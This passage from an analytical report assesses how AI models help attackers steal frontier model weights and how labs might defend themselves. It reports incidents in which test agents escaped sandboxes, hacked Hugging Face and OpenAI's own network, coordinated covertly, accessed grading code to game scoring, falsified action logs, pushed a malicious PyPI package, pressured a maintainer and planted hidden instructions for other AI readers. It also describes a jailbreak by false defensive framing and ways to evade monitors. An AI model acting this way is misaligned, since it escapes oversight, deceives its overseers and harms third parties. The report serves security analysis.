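But former officials no longer see current intelligence, and a private company can't tap a suspect's phone. Rosen therefore wants the US government to give labs classified threat assessments and specialist help, according to Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). A warning that a particular agency is trying to recruit a lab's staff could help the lab more than another general security review.

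### Why better security is slow and expensive

Rosen thinks the labs need to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive information. She acknowledges that this could slow the development of new models. Researchers make progress by running many small experiments, often on the newest model. If each experiment needs a second person's approval, or a trip to an isolated room, they will run fewer. They can do some of the work through software that runs the model without exposing its weights, but somebody has to build that software first, and it won't suit every experiment.

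The second obstacle is that labs rent computing from several companies. Suppose a model runs at four providers and each has an independent 5% chance of losing it to a thief in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 19%. Improving security at three of them doesn't protect the copy at the fourth. For example, Anthropic's models for the US government run on Amazon's secret and top secret clouds, where every user has a security clearance. In February the strongest of them was a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic also sold to the public on ordinary clouds, so a thief could have targeted the public version instead.

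A lab could use fewer providers, but it would have less computing power to train models and serve customers. It also can't rebuild a data centre it doesn't own. Adding special chips or hardware limits on outgoing data requires the agreement of the owner, who has other customers to consider.

Customers can also resist security measures. Anthropic plans to keep records of requests to its most capable models for 30 days, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. It has already caught several people this way who were using stolen accounts or keys. But some customers chose Anthropic on the understanding that it would keep no records, and a hospital or bank may have legal reasons to insist on that. Attackers could also steal the stored records.

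Competition makes all of these drawbacks harder to accept. Suppose strict security slows a lab's research by 10%, or about 1.2 months of progress a year. If its closest American competitor is a month behind and doesn't slow down, the lab loses its lead within a year. Now suppose a Chinese competitor is six months behind and would catch up at once by stealing the lab's model. Judged only by the lead over China, the security is worthwhile if it cuts the yearly chance of theft by more than 20 percentage points, because a 20% chance of losing a six-month lead is an expected loss of 1.2 months. Strict security could therefore help the United States as a whole but hurt the lab that adopts it.

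A rule that applied to every American lab would remove much of this problem, which is the best argument for Neuberger's view that the labs shouldn't have a choice. Chinese labs would find it harder to catch up by theft, though the rule wouldn't otherwise slow them.

Labs could make some improvements easily, without waiting for a rule. Anthropic could have given vendors keys that didn't work for Mythos Preview, and faster updates might have fixed the flaw that OpenAI's agents found in July before they reached it. Neither change would have required a new data centre or slowed much research. These weaknesses are also the ones that a moderately skilled attacker with a good model is most likely to find.

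## How much do current models add to an attacker's abilities?

Current models help a lot with ordinary hacking. They can find flaws in software, combine them into working attacks and take over a whole network in a few hours. They help less with staying hidden from an alert security team, and very little with bribing an employee or getting into a locked building.

The evidence comes from tests, accidents and real attacks, which involve different versions of the models. Testers usually switch off a model's safeguards, so their results show what a thief could do with stolen weights, or a customer could do if the safeguards failed. Real attackers mostly use models with safeguards, or cheaper ones that anyone can download.

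### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an AI agent must carry out an attack without human help. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI thinks a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system.

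Both ranges are easier than a real break-in, because the attacker starts inside the network and nobody responds to alarms. AISI has since built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest so far is Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two OpenAI models had solved it in every run they completed.

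| Range | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview (later version) | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview (later version) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its attempts on this range, which suggests a success rate of at least 78%, with 95% confidence. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). RAND's amateur attacker, with a budget of $1,000, could pay for 20 such runs. But amateurs can't rent the version that AISI tested, which had its hacking safeguards switched off.

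Thesis9 also points out that a setup error gave the model a head start and that Zero Energy had no security team. The second point matters more for a lab, because a security team can catch intruders, as Microsoft's did when Russian hackers were reading its executives' email. The result is good evidence that a model can get past a network's automatic controls, but weak evidence about what happens when people are watching.

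AISI also measures the length of hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, based on how long they take a human expert. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, or growing nearly sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks, which take experts between 8 and 12 hours, so the test can no longer measure the best models.

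How far an attacker gets depends on their budget as well as the model. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI study of seven models, found that each doubling of the computing power used in a run added about the same amount of progress, and found no point where this stopped. A state with a data centre would therefore get further than a gang using the same model with less computing power.

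### What attackers can already download

How much a new model adds to an attacker's abilities depends on what the attacker could use instead. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models with older closed ones. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap between open-weight and closed models had been six to ten months.

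The open models were also cheaper. A full-length run on a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far. Safeguards barely hindered the testers. When V4-Pro refused a few tasks, they asked again.

If open models stay four to seven months behind the best ones, attackers will soon be able to download something as good as today's best hacking models, even if nobody steals one. AISI warns that the past gap doesn't show whether open models will match the jump that began with Mythos Preview. But a few months may be long enough for attackers to use a released model to help steal its successor, since a lab that releases a model in January could have its next one ready by June.

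### Zero-days in real software

Simulated networks can't show whether a model would find flaws in software that people actually use. When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, it said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. That total depends as much on the state of the software as on the model's ability, and a thief can use only the flaws that help them reach the weights.

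Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* measures abilities closer to those an attacker needs. Irregular, a security company that tested the model with OpenAI, gave it 226 goals to achieve against real, current software and devices. None of the targets had a planted flaw or a prepared route to the goal. GPT-6 Astra achieved 86 of the goals (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 34 (15%).

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
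|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the testers' predictions of difficulty weren't very accurate. The elite challenges do seem to be harder, though there were only seven. Neither model solved any of them, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

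GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days along the way. One let attackers run commands on a widely used type of database server if they could reach it. Another was in a common web browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, the barrier that separates a web page from the rest of the computer. An attacker targeting an ordinary user would need a second flaw to get past the sandbox. Similarly, a thief would have to get past each of a lab's independent layers of defence.

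OpenAI's own experts got a stronger result. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the model took less than 12 hours to produce a working attack on a hardened kernel, the core of an operating system. The attack would let someone already on the machine gain more control over it, which a thief who had hijacked an employee's computer or an AI agent would need to do next.

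GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding detection. It succeeded 52% of the time on Irregular's short evasion tasks, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it had a perfect average on the tasks for attacking networks and exploiting flaws. If the same is true outside the laboratory, newer models are making intruders faster but doing little to help them avoid detection.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into OpenAI

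In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym on its unreleased models. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret string of text as proof. The agents worked in separate sandboxes, isolated environments with no internet access, but all could download software packages from one shared internal service. Some tasks turned out to be impossible, and agents assigned them began looking for ways to cheat.

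| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | took control of the package service through an unknown flaw | an alert the next day, but staff let the test continue |
| 4 July | used the service so heavily that it crashed | the takeover; staff shut the service down |
| 8 July | reached the internet through another unknown flaw | nothing that led it to act |
| 11 to 13 July | broke into Hugging Face | nothing that led it to act |
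| 19 July | took control of part of OpenAI's research network | an alert, after which staff stopped the test |

The agents weren't supposed to communicate, but they found a way to leave each other messages on the package service. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on this message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 agents later joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. One agent acted as a coordinator and, while it was active, handed out about a tenth of all assignments. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and together they achieved things none could have achieved alone.

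At Hugging Face, the agents combined passwords that users had accidentally published with previously unknown flaws. According to OpenAI, they went from running code on one machine to having administrator control of several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI didn't know its agents were doing this. The company connected them to the break-in on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

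The attack on OpenAI's own systems was separate. On 9 July, an agent began trying to replace a trusted piece of software in the internal package store with a version it controlled. It succeeded, though OpenAI found no sign that any other system ran the fake version. On 19 July, agents used the recently published Linux flaw to escape their sandbox and enter the connected network. The same day, in a different test run, agents found a secret key that earlier agents had left behind. They used it to make themselves administrators, took control of a cluster of research machines and obtained credentials for the service that stores OpenAI's secrets. They also opened connections that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. Zvi later quoted OpenAI as saying that five agents had used other agents' work that day to change test settings and retrieve private grading code.

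### What a thief could learn from it

No outsider took part, but the incident was in effect an accidental test of OpenAI's defences against an intruder, and the agents mostly got past them. The agents started inside the network with few privileges and no permission to go further, which is roughly where a thief would be after hijacking one of OpenAI's agents. From there, they got administrator control and a small part of the company's private code.

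People also misread the warnings. In June, OpenAI's staff traced the first alert to a hacking test and decided they didn't need to stop it. A human intruder who made an attack look like part of a test might have got the same response. When a lab runs hacking tests on its own network, the tests produce a lot of suspicious activity, and staff may get used to seeing it.

The key that the agents left behind is another bad sign, because an intruder can store a copy of a stolen key somewhere obscure and use it to get back in after the lab has closed the original security hole. OpenAI's agents returned this way and didn't need to keep a hidden program running.

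In some respects, the danger from outside attackers is smaller than the incident suggests. OpenAI supplied the computing power to run tens of thousands of agents, and an outside attacker would have to pay for that power or steal it. OpenAI had also switched off the filters that would normally block hacking. The model that did most of the work was an internal prototype, trained to be unusually persistent, that OpenAI never meant to release.

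In other respects it understates the danger. The agents were trying to pass a test, and spent much of their time on problems a thief wouldn't care about, such as fooling the scorer. They were also conspicuous, crashing the service they depended on. A thief with the same model could choose better targets and tell the agents to work slowly.

The agents weren't looking for weights, and OpenAI's account of the attack on its own network describes stolen credentials and administrator rights, not a stolen model. Of the six stages in the earlier calculation, the incident provides the most evidence about gaining privileges and reaching more important systems, and little about copying terabytes of data and getting them out.

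METR also found that agents had practised falsifying the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts it checked, an agent had made one command look like another, though only on a small scale. A lab that uses these records to catch a misbehaving or hijacked agent could miss something important, so it needs a second record that the agents can't alter.

METR's three investigators had only six days at OpenAI and more text than they could read, so they relied heavily on AI tools that often made mistakes. The attack on OpenAI's own network was outside the scope of their investigation, so the public has only the company's account of it. OpenAI had some reason to play the breach down, but its account is detailed and embarrassing enough to be fairly credible.

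### Other models that escaped their tests

Anthropic has found four cases of its own, one more than it first disclosed. An outside company had built hacking tests for Claude and left them connected to the internet by mistake. The models had instructions to attack fictional targets but attacked real ones. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

In the worst incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's database. AI labs depend heavily on Python packages, so a thief might try the same method. But the model didn't choose its victims, and a lab that checks new packages before installing them would be harder to attack this way.

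Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite plenty of evidence that it wasn't. This reasoning later led one of Anthropic's new monitors to conclude wrongly that no real harm was taking place. Other defences did better when Anthropic tried them on records of the incidents. The filters on Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the original cases. This supports the view that a released model with good filters gives attackers much less help than a stolen copy.

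In AISI's July incident, the agent that tried to plant malicious code used its fake accounts to pressure a volunteer who maintained the software. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the volunteer became suspicious and refused the code. The agent then edited its earlier messages to look harmless. It also left hidden instructions where other people's AI assistants might read and follow them. None of this caused known harm, but in several of the cases only an alert person prevented it.

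These methods were unusual. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that in most of that summer's incidents, which also involved models from Google and Meta, the models got in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. A careful lab can prevent many of these break-ins without new technology.

In April 2026, before it knew about its incidents, Anthropic decided that its exposure was growing faster than its security, partly because Mythos was good enough to attract well-resourced thieves. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to weights, and made its computing clusters block outgoing traffic by default. The company now sees attacks on its systems by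 hijacked models, its own or other people's, as a risk it has to plan for.

### Attackers who used AI

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The hackers got Claude to cooperate by telling it that it was doing defensive work for a security company. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and made a handful of decisions in each attack. Only a few of the attacks succeeded. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its claims.

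Ten months later, Anthropic found that every kind of attacker it investigated, including individuals, was working in much the same way. Anyone can now download software that directs a model through the steps of an attack. The company says that an operation's sophistication no longer shows who is behind it, so a lab can't tell from an intruder's skill whether it's dealing with a state.

The Russian group in that report is probably Midnight Blizzard, which showed it could get into a very well-defended company without AI when it read the email of Microsoft's leaders in 2023. With AI, the group pursued more than 20 organisations, and people stepped in mainly to adjust the automated work. It also stole the development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built, what parts it used and who supplied them. A group that stole training code from a lab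 would have to do similar work to understand it.

AI mostly helped the criminals in the report work at a larger scale. One downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords that developers had left in the code. Others collected login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. A lab may keep passwords out of its own code, but searches that large could easily expose one of its suppliers.

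None of the hacking cases involved Fable or Mythos. Those models' filters may have deterred attackers, or attackers may have found weaker models good enough. Someone may also have used Fable or Mythos without Anthropic noticing. The report can't show how much the strongest models would help a real attacker, because it covers only abuse that Anthropic caught, and Anthropic chose the most striking examples.

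British officials see a wider range of victims. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that, as of 3 November, they had not seen attackers exploit more software flaws to match the surge in flaws being found and fixed. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. These attacks exploited familiar weaknesses, and the AI agents used tools that a typical hacker could already get. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) adds that many attackers ran cheap open models or bought access from illegal resellers.

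AI has so far helped attackers most against organisations that neglect basic security. The leading labs aren't among the worst of these organisations, but some of their suppliers may be. States could be doing more with AI than the public record shows. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) mentions reports that suspected Chinese hackers used autonomous AI against several government bodies in an Asian country in August of that year. The paper gives few details, and Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services.

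### Estimating uplift stage by stage

Stories about attacks show that AI helped but not how much. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to put numbers on it for nine kinds of attack. They calculate the harm from each kind in a year as:

harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

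Because this formula multiplies its four factors, the expected harm would roughly double if AI raised each one by only 20%.

First, the researchers estimated each factor for attackers with little or no AI, using past attacks and expert reviews. They estimated the chance of success by dividing an attack into steps using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what hackers do, and giving each step its own probability. They then took tasks of increasing difficulty from two standard hacking tests. For one kind of attack, nine security experts estimated how much each factor would change if attackers had a model that could do a given task. The experts gave a range for each answer, discussed their disagreements and answered again. For the other kinds of attack, the researchers used language models in place of experts. Finally, they drew thousands of random values from the ranges to produce an overall estimate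 with its uncertainty.

AI available in 2025 increased the expected harm in seven of the nine cases. All four factors contributed, so AI helped attackers make more attempts and improved those attempts. Neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more.

AI helped attackers most with getting in, running malicious code, and "impact", which in ATT&CK means damaging or disrupting the victim's systems. Someone stealing a model needs the first two but not the third. They also need to get the data out, which ATT&CK treats as a separate category, and AI helped less with that.

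These estimates are educated guesses. The experts disagreed most about quantities, such as how many more people would attempt an attack, and disagreed more as the test tasks got harder. The simulated experts' probability estimates were similar to the humans', but their quantity estimates were usually lower. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. Models have also improved greatly since the study.

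For a lab, the method is more useful than the results. A lab could estimate each stage of an attack on its own network, give the newest model to a red team (people hired to attack the lab), and replace the estimates with what the team achieves. It would also need to measure the chance that one attacker succeeds once. Murray and colleagues instead measure economic damage per year, which suits ransomware gangs with thousands of victims.

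### What carries over to a theft from a lab

The table applies the evidence to a top-priority attempt to steal the weights from a lab with competent defences. The ratings are judgements rather than measurements.

| Part of the theft | Help from AI | What still holds the thief back |
|---|---|---|
| Researching staff and suppliers, sending phishing messages | large | hardware login keys, suspicious employees |
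| Finding flaws and building attacks | large | fully hardened systems, several layers of defence |
| Gaining privileges and moving through the network | large | strict separation between systems |
| Staying hidden for weeks or months | moderate | a security team that is watching |
| Getting terabytes out | small | limits built into hardware |
| Recruiting or planting an insider | small | time, trust and money |
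| Getting into buildings or tampering with equipment | very small | guards, locks and distance |

The fourth row is the most uncertain. The Russian group's agents could get malware past security products, but a program that recognises malware is easier to fool than a person who notices odd behaviour. The longest of Anthropic's runaway tests lasted less than a day and a half, whereas a careful state might wait inside a lab's network for months until a new model finishes training. No public test measures whether an agent can wait that long, and such a test would take months to run.

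AI may start to help attackers more when they try to recruit or plant insiders. It can search for employees with debts or grievances, write convincing messages and support a fake job applicant in an interview. AISI's agent tried something similar when it pressured the volunteer, but it failed. Someone also has to hand over the bribe, and few employees would risk prison for a stranger.

Stages that AI can't speed up limit how much it helps an attacker overall. Suppose a thief has a 50% chance of success at each of four hacking stages and a 10% chance at each of the last two, copying the weights and getting them out of the lab's network. With ten attempts a year, the chance of at least one theft that year is about 0.6%. If AI made all four hacking stages certain to succeed, the chance would still be under 10%. A lab that doubts it can keep up with AI at finding software flaws can still protect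 itself at the last two stages.

Who gains most from AI also depends on these two stages. Suppose AI raises a gang's chance of success at each hacking stage from 40% to 80%, and a state's from 70% to 85%. Suppose also that the state has a 50% chance at each of the last two stages because it can use insiders and special equipment. The gang's chance at those last two stages depends on how well the lab guards them.

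| Attacker | One attempt without AI | One attempt with AI |
|---|---|---|
| State | 6% | 13% |
| Gang, last two stages well guarded (10% each) | 0.03% | 0.4% |
| Gang, last two stages poorly guarded (50% each) | 0.6% | 10% |

In both cases the gang's chance becomes 16 times as high, while the state's only about doubles. But against a lab with strong final barriers, the gang's chance starts so low that the state accounts for nearly all the added danger, and it would take about 18 such gangs to add as much as the state. Against a lab with weak final barriers, one gang adds more danger than the state.

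Today's leading labs are probably somewhere in between. Anthropic, for example, limits outgoing data at the network level. Until labs build such limits into hardware, mid-level groups probably gain more from each new model than leading states do, at least in stealing weights. These groups stand to gain even more in stealing training secrets that fit in a short document, because the final barriers hardly exist for them.

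Leading states gain in a different way, because AI can do the routine work while an agency's best people focus on the few problems that models can't solve, such as a hardened system or a reluctant insider. An agency can also pay for far more computing than a gang can, and the AISI study suggests that extra computing keeps producing results.

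## Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

The most serious objection to the theft loop is that a lab can use its own models to find and fix flaws in its systems, and it has each new model before anyone else. By the time attackers can rent the model, the lab may have already fixed the flaws they would use it to find. Each release would then leave the lab safer than before, and the loop would never start.

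In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it used Claude to review its own code and had found Claude "extremely effective" at securing its systems, though it was also launching a product that reviews code for customers.

Early access to a model can give defenders a head start of months. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders on 7 April 2026, and it was the first model to finish The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 finished the same simulation in July, once in ten attempts. Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model by 27 July, so defenders had less than four months before attackers could expect a free model that sometimes did the same. The head start was longer for harder work. In 41 tests on the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, Kimi K3 never managed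 to run code of its own choosing, while the best closed models did so in about 20.

### How models help a defender

Defenders have an advantage in looking for flaws because they have the source code and design documents, while attackers often have only the finished program. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as highly severe, equal to almost a fifth of the highly severe flaws it fixed in all of 2025 (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*). Mozilla then tested Mythos Preview on Firefox, and found and fixed 271 more flaws.

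The second search helped Firefox users, but it also showed how much the first one had missed. Suppose a new model could find 20 flaws in a lab's systems, and the lab finds and fixes 18 of them. Attackers using the same model will probably miss the same two. If they have a 10% chance of finding each, they have a 19% chance of finding at least one. With a better model that has a 90% chance of finding each, that rises to 99%. The lab's head start protects it only while its model is at least as good as the attackers', and someone who steals an unreleased model can end that advantage immediately.

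Rewriting software in newer programming languages can remove whole classes of flaws at once. Most of the flaws that Anthropic has published from its searches of open-source code are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes data where it shouldn't. Newer languages prevent most of these, but people have rarely had time to translate millions of lines of old code, and AI could do much of that work. Some memory errors would still get through. Claude found a serious one in Firecracker, a tool that isolates programs from the machine they run on, even though Firecracker is mostly written in one of these safer languages.

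AI could also help prove mathematically that a program does exactly what its specification requires. The Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI* points out that an ideal defender's system would have no flaws, so even an ideal attacker couldn't break in. A lab can't prove its whole network correct, but it could start with the small programs that protect the weights, such as the one that limits outgoing data. A proof doesn't help if the specification is wrong or if someone gives an attacker a password.

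Models can also read far more logs than a security team can. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, lists better threat detection among the main benefits of AI for defenders. Detection may be the most useful of these benefits against AI-assisted intruders, because newer models have improved much less at hiding than at breaking in.

### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is the largest public test of AI for defence so far. Anthropic started it in April 2026 to let the makers of important software use Mythos Preview before attackers had anything similar. After a month, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them rated high or critical, and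 thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

Anthropic itself has also searched open-source software, including code its own systems depend on. Its running totals include results from other Claude models (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
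| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without an outside check, so some of those are probably false alarms. The delays occur because people have to reproduce each flaw, write it up, design a fix and test it, and many maintainers are volunteers. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

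In May, Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. At that point, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported, so the average probably leaves out the slow cases. By early September they had patched 421 flaws of all kinds, and they patched another 208 over the next eight weeks. At that pace, they would need more than three years to fix everything already reported.

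Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, thinks even these totals are too generous. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's detailed ledger. Part of the gap may be because Anthropic withholds details until a disclosure period ends. Garrity also found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six, all of low severity. Claude also seems to overstate how severe flaws are. According to Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), it rated 91.5% of one set of flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

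Attackers have used only two of the 442 flaws Garrity has traced to Anthropic. He therefore doubts that the flaws were ever very dangerous, but the low number could also be because the fixes arrived in time. More than 1,600 of the ledger's 7,349 entries are duplicates. If many of these are flaws that someone else found first, different searchers often find the same flaws, and attackers can probably find them too. In that case, a flaw waiting to be patched is a real danger, but patching it also removes one that attackers would have found.

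Companies that fix their own code move much faster than volunteers. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's code-scanning product patched over 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview. A lab is in the same position when it repairs its own systems, but for the open-source software those systems depend on, it has to wait for the maintainers or write the patch itself.

### Could AI make security much easier?

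Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made a more ambitious case for defenders in *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* (2024). He focuses less on software flaws than on strict security rules that companies don't adopt because they take too much work. He concentrates on insiders, partly because most outside attackers first have to pose as insiders.

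An AI could review every command an employee types, stop the most suspicious ones and flag others for a colleague to check. It could also investigate alarms that nobody has time for, and write the long, tedious lists of permissions that give each program only the access it needs. His most radical proposal would take dangerous access away from people altogether. Engineers would make requests to an AI administrator in plain English instead of running commands on a sensitive machine themselves. They could still ask for something harmful, but it would be harder to disguise than in a cleverly written command.

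A spy might learn to fool such an AI after a hundred tries, but an employee caught on the first try doesn't get another. In the loop calculation, an attacker who had a 50% chance of passing each of six stages, and could retry each stage once unnoticed, had an 86% chance of a theft within a year. If the lab catches 90% of the failed tries before the attacker can repeat them, that chance falls to about 19%.

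Labs have since adopted some of this, including Anthropic with its AI supervisor. One reader of the essay pointed out that AI can't check actions that nobody records, and that complete records are expensive to collect. Anthropic had this problem with the unmonitored agents that deleted other jobs. The reader added that someone who knows the lab is watching one tool can switch to another.

Another reader thought the security AI would itself become the best target for an intruder. An intruder who controlled it could delete evidence, approve their own requests and have it accuse anyone who noticed. Nobody has reported an attack like that, though METR found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring.

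Releasing a model also weakens the claim that spies can't practise. Shlegeris accepts that they could go home and study public models, or have their government do it for them. If the lab monitors them with a model it also sells, or a closely related one, they can practise against the public version as often as they like. A lab could avoid this by using a monitor that no outsider can query.

Shlegeris was "very unsure" whether these methods would greatly reduce the overall risk. His case is strongest for protecting weights, because an AI that checks every command has a good chance of detecting an attempt to copy terabytes, but it can do much less to protect training methods.

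### What holds defenders back

For each flaw, a lab is in a race with attackers. It is exposed for roughly:

time to find the flaw + time to fix it + time to install the fix − head start

Suppose a lab has a model eight weeks before attackers get anything as good. If the lab needs three weeks to find and repair a flaw in its own code, it finishes with five weeks to spare. If finding and repairing a flaw in a supplier's product takes 18 weeks, the lab is exposed for ten weeks.

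Attackers can also use a patch to find the flaw it fixes, by comparing the old version with the new one. Anyone who hasn't installed the patch is then in more danger than before.

The number of patches is growing quickly. The Linux kernel project alone fixed more than a thousand flaws in October, Martin reported. Atlassian, whose products many companies use for code and internal documents, announced fixes for 318 in a November bulletin, according to CESNET's *Overview of interesting vulnerabilities*. Installing updates without testing them can break things, so even a careful company needs time. The Record reported that the NCSC has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave" and warned that they may have to give up some old systems that nobody can secure.

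A lab can't repair everything it depends on. Anthropic has promised to scan every open-source package it adopts in future, which is a good use of its models. But it can't scan every contractor's private systems, and scanning wouldn't have stopped a vendor's worker from sharing a key. Attackers also plant malicious code in public libraries, sometimes so that other people's AI agents will spread it.

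Insiders are even harder to defend against, because software patches can't remove an employee's need for money or grievance. Monitoring can catch insiders when they act, but it can't stop them from using what they are allowed to know.

Defensive agents also create a risk. An agent that reads every log and repairs every server needs almost exactly the access an intruder wants. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that last August the NCSC urged organisations to keep AI agents in sandboxes, supervise them and limit their access. These controls are sensible, but they also limit how much the agents can help. An agent that can only read logs can't shut out an intruder, but giving it the power to shut down servers means that anyone who hijacked it could do a lot of damage. A lab can split the work among several agents with different permissions, but it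 then has more agents to protect.

### Warnings from the NCSC and the industry

The NCSC doubts that defenders can use AI as freely as attackers. Dave Chismon, one of its technology chiefs, made this argument in *One does not simply defend agentically* in September 2026. As Martin recounts it, an attacker's agent gets a clear signal when an exploit works, so it can keep trying until one does. A defender's agent often can't tell whether it has succeeded. Its mistakes also happen on live systems, where a bad firewall rule can cause the outage the defender was trying to prevent. A person therefore has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

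Chismon advises starting with low-risk work, such as summarising intelligence for analysts, and judging other tasks partly by how far a mistake would spread and how easily someone could undo it. The NCSC is building its own system of defensive agents, called Cyber Shield, but he warns organisations not to wait for such systems. His argument applies best to agents that act on live networks. Searching code for flaws is much closer to an attacker's work, because a program can check whether a flaw is real, and a mistake there mostly wastes people's time.

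Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, has been more hopeful. He thinks tools like Mythos Preview could help defence overall if companies secure them properly, according to TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a 'net positive' for UK cyber security*. Both views could be right if AI helps attackers first and defenders later, once defenders have worked through the backlog of old flaws.

The industry has described the same period as an opportunity. In late August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an open letter calling for a worldwide effort on cyber defence (Crellin, 2026, *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*). "We have a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses," they wrote in OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. They expected AI-enabled attacks to become far more common and sophisticated in the coming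 months. They want every organisation to treat the problem as an emergency, governments to pay for the defence of essential services, and AI companies to provide models, money and practical help.

The signatories don't estimate how much time defenders have left. Many of them sell AI or security products, so they would benefit from the spending they recommend. But their warning is awkward for them, because each time a lab releases a model that is better at hacking, defenders have less time.

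### One lab and everyone else

A rich lab can use AI to defend itself much better than the average organisation can. It has the newest model, owns much of the code it runs, and can afford to have thousands of agents search its systems for flaws. It can also move engineers from other work to urgent security repairs, as Anthropic did in April. A hospital with ten-year-old equipment and two IT staff may gain little from a model that finds 300 more flaws if the staff can't fix them.

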